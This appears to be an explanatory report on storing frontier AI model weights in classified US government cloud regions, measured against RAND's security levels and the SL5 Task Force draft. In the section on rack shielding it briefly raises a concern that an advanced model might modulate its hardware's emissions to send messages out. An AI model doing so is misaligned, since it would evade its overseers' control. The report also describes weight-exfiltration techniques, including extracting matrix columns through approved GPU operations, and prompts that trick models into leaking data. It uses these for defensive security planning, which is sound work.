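# Using classified government cloud regions to protect frontier AI model weights

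## Security levels for model weights and the cloud regions built for classified work

Cloud companies rent out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Most regions serve any paying customer over the internet, but a few serve only governments and the organisations that work for them. These classified regions are separate from the public cloud, have no internet connection, and hold information that the United States classifies as Secret or Top Secret. Amazon and Microsoft each run several.

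The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) are worth stealing, and the likely thieves include the foreign intelligence services that classified cloud regions must keep out. A developer might therefore put its weights in an existing region, hoping to reach high security sooner than it could by building a new site to the same standard. Whether this would work depends on what high security means for weights, what a classified region provides, and several assumptions that connect the two.

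### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts until the network's outputs are useful. Anyone who has the weights, the network's layout (its architecture) and enough computers can then run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the data, the improvements in method, and the computing. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate. The thief would still need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

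A developer whose model weights leak loses control over the model as well as money. A company that sells access to its model can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added that whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training. The developer can't make leaked weights secret again. RAND counts at least one such leak, and arguably two, involving one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

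The size of frontier weights helps the defender, since they run to terabytes and most people who use a model never need to read the raw file. If a two-terabyte file sits behind a link that passes at most one megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. Size doesn't protect the architecture, which an engineer can memorize, and Thiergart makes the same point about algorithmic secrets, which may amount to a couple of lines of code. Even very good security for weights therefore protects only part of what a rival would want.

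### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers based their security levels on what different attackers can do. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, ranging from guessed passwords and bribes to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. Eight of the attacks were rated probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that worries only about criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

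Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
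| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and the company's own insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing), four layers |
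| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to the government's for its most sensitive intelligence, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ more in the attacker's effort than in who the attacker is, and the same foreign intelligence service may appear at both levels. At SL4, it treats the developer as one target among many, and RAND has in mind states that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year. At SL5, it has a dedicated team and tools built to attack that developer.

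The definitions are also worded more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The wording reflects RAND's interviews with experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore a compromise among experts, and RAND offers them as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard. The levels are still the common vocabulary, and Thiergart used them in her talk as terms that most of the audience would already know.

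In 2024 RAND judged that no one could meet SL5. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The benchmark therefore keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users, and RAND said more research was needed before those copies could meet SL5. It expected developers to need help from the national security community.

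There is little public evidence of which security level each developer has reached, because companies do not publish their own. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She deals with these companies, but her estimate is now more than a year old, and developers may have advanced since. She was more certain that no frontier developer was safe from a state that made it a priority target. She pointed to Google, which many people regard as a leader in security but which had lost more than 500 documents about chip design to a departing engineer.

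### What makes a region classified

The US classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Information is Secret if disclosure could cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage." Some intelligence is also designated Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which restricts it to people an agency has approved for that particular subject. At SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret information with this added restriction (TS/SCI).

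An official must accredit a building or computer system before it may hold such material. Two US intelligence community directives govern most of this process. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for secure rooms and buildings, including wall construction and door control. A place that meets them is called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). ICD 503 covers computer systems. Under it, a responsible official weighs the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and, if that risk is acceptable, signs an authorization to operate.

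The defence department's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains a separate scale for cloud services. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four Impact Levels. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 (IL6) is for classified information up to Secret. DISA first gives a cloud service a provisional authorization. The defence office that wants to use the service must then assess the system it has built there and accept the risk itself. The region's approval therefore does not cover what a customer installs in it, and a developer that moved its model-serving software into an IL6 region should expect a separate review of that software.

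IL6 also determines much of a Secret region's design. DISA requires dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other clouds, but expects the region to match the commercial product exactly or closely. That is attractive to an AI developer because its engineers would already know the services. The region connects to its users through SIPRNet, the defence department's network for Secret traffic, or through other approved circuits. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which summarises an earlier edition of DISA's rules, describes such a region as a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet. The rules allow software to separate government tenants from one another and require physical separation only from outsiders such as the general public.

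Top Secret regions follow the same pattern under the intelligence community's rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, both physically and by network, with cleared US citizens providing support around the clock. Microsoft calls its own Top Secret regions air-gapped, with systems authorised under ICD 503 and buildings accredited to ICD 705. It also advertises native connections from those regions to classified networks. "Air-gapped" here therefore means that a region has no path to the internet, though it may still connect to other classified networks. An attacker who reaches one of those networks by some other route is closer to reaching the region itself.

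Another label, IL7, came into wide use in 2026. On 1 May the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" networks. The final list had eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not define either term. DISA's 2025 scale stops at 6, and its guide leaves work above Secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while the German broadcaster DW reported that IL6 and IL7 both stop at Secret. IL7 most likely means Top Secret and above, since IL6 already covers Secret. Developers cannot check a region against IL7 because it is not a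 published standard.

### The regions and their dates

AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* gives the company's chronology, and AWS (2025) announced the newest opening. Microsoft's dates are more scattered. Microsoft dates the unveiling of Azure Government Secret to October 2017, and its *Enabling government to advance the mission* (2019) describes the service as still in private preview, awaiting accreditation, eighteen months later.

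| Region | Highest classification | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud (US-West) | Sensitive but unclassified | 2011 |
| AWS Top Secret-East | Top Secret | 2014 |
| AWS Secret (now Secret-East) | Secret | 2017 |
| AWS Top Secret-West | Top Secret | Announced 2021 |
| AWS Secret-West | Secret | 22 October 2025 |
| Azure Government Secret (three regions) | Secret | Unveiled October 2017; two regions in preview April 2019; accreditation and a third region followed |
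| Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | General availability 2021 |

The table includes GovCloud, which is not a classified region, because it was Amazon's first government region and because people often confuse it with the others.

Azure Government Secret was still waiting for permission to hold Secret data a year and a half after its unveiling, even though Microsoft had ample resources and the government wanted the product. Microsoft later reported IL6 and ICD 503 authorization, ICD 705 facilities and a third region, with more than 500 miles between sites. One reason to use classified regions is that their providers have already gone through this long process.

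Google's ordinary cloud is authorized only up to IL5, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. For classified work, Google instead sells Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped system that can run in a customer's own building, and in April 2024 it announced US authorization for Secret and Top Secret missions. Among allied governments, Australia announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its own defence and intelligence agencies, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that AWS had won a contract to host classified material for Britain's defence and intelligence agencies. Neither project has the long operating record of the American regions, which are the natural candidates for an American developer.

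### The argument for the faster route

RAND's SL5 benchmark includes an isolated network, heavy physical guarding, supervised access and TS/SCI-equivalent protection. Accredited buildings with much of this already exist, and the companies that run them also host a great deal of commercial AI. This suggests that a developer could secure its weights against the strongest attackers sooner by placing them in a classified region than by building its own site. The argument depends on six premises, and the consequences differ depending on which one fails. Without enough computing, the region might still be useful for storing a finished model, but a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server would defeat the purpose altogether.

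1. Protection: a classified region, as providers really build and run it, would stop the attackers that define SL4 and SL5. The TS/SCI line in RAND's benchmark speaks for this. But it is one line among many, and a draft SL5 standard goes into finer detail, down to an isolated subnetwork that alone may touch the weights. Accreditation is no guarantee either, since RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and suffered severe breaches anyway.

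2. Exclusivity: the weights exist in the classified region and nowhere else. RAND is blunt that a less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft, however good the rest of the system is. Yet developers use their models for training, research, internal work and paying customers, and the customers arrive over the internet. The models that already run on classified networks, Anthropic's Claude among them, are mostly commercial products with copies elsewhere.

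3. Admission: the government will let a private developer in to protect its own property. DISA does allow some sensitive unclassified data at IL6, which is what most weights would be. Its list of IL6 customers, though, consists of government bodies and of contractors who operate Secret systems for the defence department. The door opened somewhat in June 2026. Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry* describes a service on which cleared contractors and research institutions can run classified workloads that they own themselves. A developer whose weights are not classified, and who has no classified contract, does not obviously qualify.

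4. Capacity: the regions contain enough GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, for whatever the developer wants to do there. AWS promises customers of its Secret cloud hundreds or thousands of servers on demand, which does not reveal how many of them carry GPUs. Holding a finished model for safekeeping needs almost none, serving it to a limited group needs some, and training its successor could need more than any region built for government work has to spare.

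5. Time and cost: the route is faster than building, at a price the developer can bear. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, says that the new industry service cuts the set-up of Secret environments from months to days, as Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports. His figure is for organisations that already have their clearances. A fair comparison starts the clock earlier, when the developer first applies, and sets the total against the years that RAND expects some SL5 measures to take.

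6. Acceptable control: the developer, and the public, can live with the power that this arrangement gives the government. Officials would decide who may enter the building and whether the system may keep running. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and it warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. There is also the risk of a quarrel. Breaking Defense reports that the administration tried to ban Claude from government work while the model was in use on classified networks, and that lawsuits followed. A developer in such a dispute would not want its only copy of the weights behind the other side's doors.

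## How the rules for classified regions compare with security levels 4 and 5

Accreditation determines which information a system may hold, while a RAND security level describes which attackers the system should withstand. The two tend to rise together, because the secrets whose loss would do the most harm also attract the most capable spies. But neither guarantees the other, so a region authorised for Top Secret work does not necessarily meet SL5.

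The rules for classified systems start from the harm that disclosure would cause, and the official who authorizes a system also considers how badly the agency needs it. An agency with an urgent need may accept more risk, so two systems with the same authorization can differ considerably in how hard they are to steal from. RAND started by asking whether a particular class of attacker would fail, but the authorization procedure does not require anyone to show this.

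The rules for classified regions and the security levels are also designed to protect different assets. Governments mostly keep documents, messages and images that many cleared people need to read, so much of their security consists of deciding who may read what. Hardly anyone needs to read model weights, but many chips load and use them for every query. Rules about who may read data do little to stop a program that runs the model properly but also copies out its weights a few at a time.

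RAND's benchmarks mention government regimes, but complying with one of them is not equivalent to meeting a whole security level. RAND gives GovCloud as an example of a suitable cloud network at SL3. At SL4 it calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US programme that approves cloud services for unclassified federal data. But FedRAMP High is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4, and TS/SCI-equivalent protection is one of 17 that it adds at SL5. Several of the others concern the developer's own conduct, so a cloud provider cannot supply them. At SL4, for example, the developer vets its investors, employs people who can find unknown software flaws, and pays a team to keep attacking the interface to its weights.

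### The controls side by side

The SL5 Task Force has made the most detailed public attempt to turn SL5 into engineering requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project inside a nonprofit. The Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter instructions for a particular use. The draft covers only what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so the Task Force may have left out some controls only because they can be added quickly later.

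TEMPEST is the US government's name for information leaks through equipment's electromagnetic emissions, and for the countermeasures against them.

| Area | RAND's measures | Task Force draft for SL5 | IL6, ICD 503 and ICD 705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | SL4: isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output. SL5: a completely isolated network | No outside connections at all; a further isolated subnetwork for the weights | No internet connection, but links to classified networks; at IL6, software may separate government tenants |
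| Building | SL4: more guards, logs of all access. SL5: supervised access for everyone, routine device inspections | ICD 705 construction, interlocking entry doors, two authorised people present at all times | ICD 705 construction and alarms, with government accreditation |
| Emissions | SL4: protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks. SL5: advanced measures such as added noise | Shielded perimeter, conditioned power, shielded racks for the weights | TEMPEST countermeasures that vary with the site |
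| Personnel | SL4: advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests. SL5: protection for key individuals | Five private vetting tiers, with rescreening every 13 to 18 months | Government investigations and clearances |
| Supply chain | SL4: software with a verifiable origin. SL5: hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Screening of suppliers, several sources for critical parts, tests on samples of AI chips | General controls for federal systems, plus some government-only supplier programmes |
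| Hardware | SL4: audited hardware, confidential computing when available. SL5: mathematical verification of key components | AI chips that shut out their host machine and resist tampering | Validated encryption and start-up checks on components that support them; no rules specific to AI chips |
| Software | SL4: a strict list of permitted applications. SL5: an active search for unknown flaws | Only tested and signed code near the weights | Lists of permitted software; separate approval of each customer's system |

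A classified region does well in the upper rows. Its personnel security is stronger than anything a private company can arrange, and its walls follow the rules that the Task Force copied. It does worst on hardware and software, where the measures it still lacks are the ones closest to the weights. It is closer to meeting SL4 than SL5. A Secret or Top Secret region already has the isolation, guards and emissions controls for SL4, and IL6 includes FedRAMP High. It would still lack the hardware limit on output and, in most cases, confidential computing that covers a whole cluster of AI chips.

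### What a classified region already supplies

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain the developer's SL5 network, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone is effectively a SCIF. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping from outside. It has no wireless equipment, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Pipes, ducts and cables may cross the barrier only if it stays intact. Guards must reach an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open and within 15 minutes if it is in approved safes. Running servers can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute rule presumably applies to weights.

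The Task Force took all of this from ICD 705 and its technical standards, and included it in version 0.1 because a company can't add it on short notice. An existing region that meets ICD 705 therefore saves a developer real work, but some regions may not meet it. ICD 705 governs Sensitive Compartmented Information, and a data centre that holds only ordinary Secret material may follow other rules. Microsoft, however, advertises ICD 705 facilities for its Secret regions.

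Government accreditation also provides an independent check that the contractor built the facility properly. Under the draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager instead certifies that its own building meets ICD 705. The Task Force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification.

The difference is larger for staff vetting. The draft sorts every position in the company into five Sensitivity Levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Each employee fills in a "Private SF-86", a background questionnaire modeled on the government's security clearance form, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. But the company may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. The Task Force concedes that private vetting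 is "inherently limited" and that developers may need government help to match the threat. It is also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and whether laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring it wants. In a classified region, the operators already hold government clearances, though the developer's own employees would need them too.

The government and its contractors can also get some equipment more easily, such as Type 1 encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies for classified traffic. The draft instead requires two commercial encryptors from different manufacturers in series on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Each must be validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a civilian standard. The Task Force says that Type 1 devices may be preferable where the government cooperates, and it has not decided whether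 the commercial ones are strong enough. It makes a similar remark about the Trusted Foundry programme, a government scheme for buying chips from vetted manufacturers.

Classified regions resemble SL5 less closely in network isolation. A classified region serves many agencies and connects them to classified networks, while the SL5 network in the draft belongs to one developer and carries only that developer's work on its models. A whole region therefore can't be an SL5 network. At most it could house one, in a partition that the other tenants couldn't reach, with stronger separation than the software boundary that IL6 allows between government customers.

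### What the draft adds around the weights

The Task Force places a smaller, stricter network inside the SL5 network and calls it a Weight Enclave. The enclave is air-gapped and holds the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them, whether for training, running the models (inference), or research into their internal workings. Everything else stays outside and communicates with the enclave only through controlled interfaces. A developer can have several enclaves and can run less dangerous models outside them.

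An enclave blocks every program by default, except those that have passed tests suited to a nation-state threat and received a cryptographic signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, as machine-learning researchers ordinarily do. The Task Force lets researchers, and the models themselves, run unreviewed experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network, but the restriction is still heavy. RAND noted in 2024 that popular tools for debugging and for studying models' internals are designed for full access to the weights, and so fail even its SL3 rules.

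Next, hardware at the enclave's edge caps how fast data can leave, so that an attacker who has beaten every other defence still can't get the model out in a useful time. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives the example of an interface for researchers that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND suggests assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief could store each weight in only four bits and still have a good model, or could take only part of it. Even at a tenth of the size, copying the model through that interface would take almost 30 years.

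The cap is much harder to apply when the model has many users. At about four bytes per token, 400 kilobytes an hour is under 30 tokens a second, enough for perhaps one conversation. A service that sends out a million tokens a second produces about four megabytes of traffic a second, so a terabyte of stolen weights would fit into three days of its traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly over rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The Task Force says that its cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that developers otherwise need other controls. It also suggests saving bandwidth by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment that a weaker model then carries out.

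A classified region that served a limited group of officials would fit under such a cap more easily than a public product would. But the cap must be enforced in hardware, and cloud customers ordinarily configure the provider's network through software and do not install devices in its data centres. The provider would therefore have to agree to build the limiter and let the developer check it.

The Task Force also confines each enclave to a single facility. Enclaves at different sites may not connect over a network, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media under guard. The Task Force acknowledges that this has significant implications for companies that spread one training run over several sites, but doesn't solve the problem. The single-facility rule also suits cloud regions poorly, because cloud storage services commonly keep copies of a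 file in more than one of a region's data centres so that a fire at one doesn't destroy it. A developer would have to turn that feature off, or do without the services that depend on it.

The racks that process the weights need their own metal shielding in addition to the building's. The National Security Agency's specification requires 100 decibels of attenuation from one kilohertz to ten gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power ten-billion-fold. One reason for the shielding is that spies could reconstruct data from stray emissions. A newer concern is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. Whether every rack needs to meet the full specification is undecided, and the cloud provider would have to pay for rebuilding an occupied data hall around shielded racks.

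Under the draft, only custodians at the highest Sensitivity Level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need two approvals, at least one of them from a custodian. The draft calls for technology to enforce this, for instance by splitting a key so that neither holder can use it alone. Many classified facilities use similar two-person rules. But in a rented region, the people in the room would be the cloud provider's cleared staff, and their clearances wouldn't make them custodians of the developer's weights.

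Incoming data must be screened too, because an attacker who can't reach the enclave may try to get the developer to bring malicious material in. All outside data waits in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until an automated screen has examined it. Besides ordinary malicious code, the screen has to look for poisoned training data and for prompts that would trick a model into leaking or sabotaging something. People then review some or all of what it quarantines. The Task Force says that reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated opponents. Classified networks also check incoming files, but for threats to conventional software.

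### Why current GPUs fall short

A GPU sits in a server whose ordinary processor, the host, starts the GPU, loads its programs and moves data in and out. The host can usually also read the GPU's memory, so anyone who controls the host's operating system can copy the weights, however strong the building's physical security is.

The Task Force wants the accelerator (its general word for GPUs and other AI chips) to treat the host as a stranger. The protection works in steps:

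1. The manufacturer embeds a secret key in each chip, in a store that the host can't read. The key serves as the chip's identity.
2. At start-up the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker controls the host completely.
3. The chip signs a record of how it started, and the sender checks that record before releasing any weights. This is called attestation.
4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip closes the relevant memory to the host, decrypts and computes, and encrypts the results before it opens the memory again.
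5. Chips that work together authenticate one another directly and encrypt the links between them.
6. The chip runs only signed programs, including the small ones that carry out single mathematical operations.

The last step is hard because an attacker can combine individually harmless operations to steal the weights. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of numbers, so developers can't forbid that operation. If a compromised host supplies a list with a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere, the result is one column of the weight matrix. The host can recover the entire matrix by repeating this for each position, using only approved code. The Task Force proposes that the chip also check the order of operations, or that developers fuse many operations into one program that releases only the final result. It is still unclear whether either approach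 would work for training and research.

Current GPUs do some of this. NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode with its H100 chip in 2023 and also offers it in the later Blackwell generation. The mode lets the chip attest to its identity and encrypt its traffic with the host. But it works with a protected virtual machine on the host's processor, so the developer still has to trust that processor and the software in the virtual machine, which can send the GPU any operations. The draft calls for chips that need no such trust. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology wasn't ready for production.

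Chips are also vulnerable to physical attack because they have to decrypt data to compute with it. Someone with the chip in a laboratory can try to read the weights from its circuits. The draft calls for tamper detection wherever unencrypted data exists, possibly with automatic erasure, and for precautions against hidden modifications during manufacture.

A developer can't retrofit most of these features. Chip designers have to include them before they send a finished design to the factory, and the Task Force lists the question of whether suitable accelerators will exist in time as still open. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the work on RAND's levels, proposed a national programme to reach SL5, with hardware security as one of its main parts.

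Classified regions have the same problem because they use the same commercial chips. DISA expects an IL6 region to match the provider's commercial service closely. A developer with its own site would have the same GPUs, so this gap doesn't favour building over renting. However, the developer's own employees would run the hosts at a private site, whereas the provider's employees run them in a classified region. Starting at SL3, RAND's benchmark rules out any third-party service with access to the weights. Until the accelerators can exclude the host, a developer that rents has to find another way to keep the provider's administrators away from the weights, or accept them as part of its own security team.

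### What general standards miss in AI data centres

The classified rules are not the only ones that fail to cover accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used civilian standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, which do not include this kind of data centre.

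Its main example is the direction of traffic. Conventional security uses equipment placed in the data's path to inspect what enters and leaves a building. A training cluster moves most of its data from chip to chip, faster than any inspection device can handle, and the network connecting the chips has no inspection points. An intruder already inside could therefore be hard to detect. Operators who do notice something may hesitate to stop a training run because every idle hour wastes expensive computing.

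The management network is a related concern. Servers contain a separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets an administrator control the machine remotely. An attacker who takes over the system that manages these controllers can spread through a whole cluster. The Foundation recommends isolating that network and protecting it as strictly as any other system in the facility. It also identifies a gap in the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training run saves so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a complete and portable model, and existing standards do too little to restrict who may access it. The remaining gaps concern firmware and electromagnetic emissions. Buyers can do little about the firmware in a cluster's many components because so few companies make the parts. Outside classified settings, standards rarely require enough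 protection against emissions.

The Foundation for American Innovation did not assess IL6 or the intelligence directives, so applying its findings to classified regions is partly guesswork. Classified sites have mostly closed the gap in emissions control, but the other gaps probably carry over, since IL6 is assembled from SP 800-53 controls. A region may even be harder to secure, because the Foundation considered only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, while in a cloud region the provider runs the management network for all its customers.

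NIST has begun its own analysis, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026 it published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which was open for comment until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers and ask what changes for AI. AI data centres pack accelerators far more densely and use more varieties of them. Their software also differs, and their storage systems draw data from outside sources and may share models with outside parties, whereas the older guidance assumed a machine for running simulations. The part of the data centre that faces outside networks also does much more than it would on a supercomputer. Like the Foundation, Guo and Tomlinson single out management controllers as a threat, along with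 the firmware that starts each server.

A classified region has a smaller outward-facing part because it serves no public traffic. Otherwise, the NIST draft, SP 800-239, can't settle much about using classified regions, because it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel effort. NIST guidance also doesn't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it. A classified region could therefore keep its accreditation and ignore SP 800-239, even after NIST finishes it.

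### The missing map from IL6 to SL5

The Task Force, the Foundation and NIST all add to existing government controls, so it should be possible to list every control that an IL6 authorization already covers and every one that SL5 still needs. Version 0.1 of the Task Force's draft doesn't include this list. The Task Force says that the complete SL5 standard will build on IL6 and promises the list in a future revision.

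The website *SL5 Control Catalog* looks like the beginning of a comparison between IL6 and SL5. It starts from IL6, which it breaks into four sets of rules: FedRAMP High, the control selections for national security systems (known as CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the defence department's additions to FedRAMP. For SL5, it then makes different selections and adds new controls. The site is a prototype at best, since it gives no author or date and two of its four optional sets of extra assumptions are still called "Placeholder".

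One of the two named sets is "Distrust Construction Firms". A developer that builds its own site can act on that distrust by choosing the contractors and supervising their work. An existing region was built years ago under the oversight of the provider and the government, so the developer would have to rely on their assurance that the construction was secure.

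## Leaks and intrusions in government-accredited systems

Intruders have breached accredited systems before, and insiders have leaked from them, so a developer that relies on the government's assurance will want to know its track record. Some of these systems resemble a classified region more than others. Agencies' own classified networks have the same kind of isolation and cleared staff. Unclassified government clouds come from the same providers as classified regions, but customers reach them over the internet. The providers' commercial clouds lack both the isolation and the clearances, although classified regions run much of the same software.

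No well-documented public case is a breach of a classified cloud region itself. This is only weak evidence that the regions are secure, because the government would probably classify a successful intrusion. The government took about two years to disclose the 2008 infection of its military networks. The regions are also newer than those networks.

### Classified networks

In 2008 someone in the Middle East used an infected flash drive to move data from an unclassified US military network to a classified one. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident in August 2010 (Associated Press, 2010). The malicious code, agent.btz, spread undetected through both kinds of network and set up what Lynn called a "digital beachhead", from which data could move to servers under foreign control. According to CHDS, a US school for homeland security officials, Lynn said that until then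 the defence department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months and helped bring about the military's new Cyber Command. Not everyone accepted Lynn's claim that a foreign intelligence agency had planted the code, and Lynn wrote only that data could leave, not that any had. The case is therefore good evidence that malware can enter an isolated network, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can get anything large out of one. The separation between networks failed because anyone with a flash drive could bridge it, and the department banned the drives in November 2008.

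A classified region needs such transfers because its provider has to bring in software updates, and a developer would have to bring in the weights and every later version. Malware on a military user's computer could also reach a Secret region's services through SIPRNet.

Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, already had access to the agency's secure networks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents from them. As a systems administrator he could search his co-workers' personal drives, and he obtained colleagues' security credentials by misleading them. He began copying in bulk in the summer of 2012, and nobody stopped him before he left for Hong Kong about ten months later, in May 2013.

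The investigation for Snowden's first Top Secret clearance produced only one unfavourable comment, and he passed a polygraph test. Three years after the leak, the committee reported that the defence department's inspector general had found the NSA still hadn't effectively implemented its new security measures. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden and didn't directly interview him or his co-workers, so its account of his motives deserves some caution, but its account of his access rests on documents and briefings from the agencies he stole from.

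Jack Teixeira, an airman who worked on computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, shared classified documents with an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* describes an inspector general's inquiry into his unit, the 102nd Intelligence Wing, separate from the criminal case. Teixeira's clearance let him read intelligence that his job didn't require, and colleagues who noticed his interest in it failed to take proper action. The network kept outsiders away from the documents but didn't stop a cleared technician from reading them.

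### From documents to weights

Both leakers took documents, which are much easier to steal than weights because a single document is useful on its own, while a small fragment of a weight file is of little use. Teixeira's leak also depended on many people having access to read the documents. Weights don't require such wide access, so a similar leak of weights should be easier to prevent.

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich drew on 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They call weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, but also write that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems. These judgments are compatible because a site that guards documents imperfectly may still guard weights fairly well.

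Snowden's method is harder to dismiss, because a systems administrator's access doesn't depend on any need to read the files. The people who maintain a classified region's servers are in a similar position. File size gives less protection against them than against a remote hacker. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes, and a bandwidth limit at the edge of a weight enclave would not slow the copying. The defences that matter against an administrator keep unapproved drives out of the machines and prevent anyone from working there alone.

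The developer also has less room for error than an intelligence agency, because one complete copy of the weights gives a thief the whole model, while a government that loses one document keeps most of its secrets. A failure like the NSA's, which let bulk copying continue for ten months, would be disastrous for a developer, even if the agency had otherwise protected individual documents well.

### Unclassified government clouds

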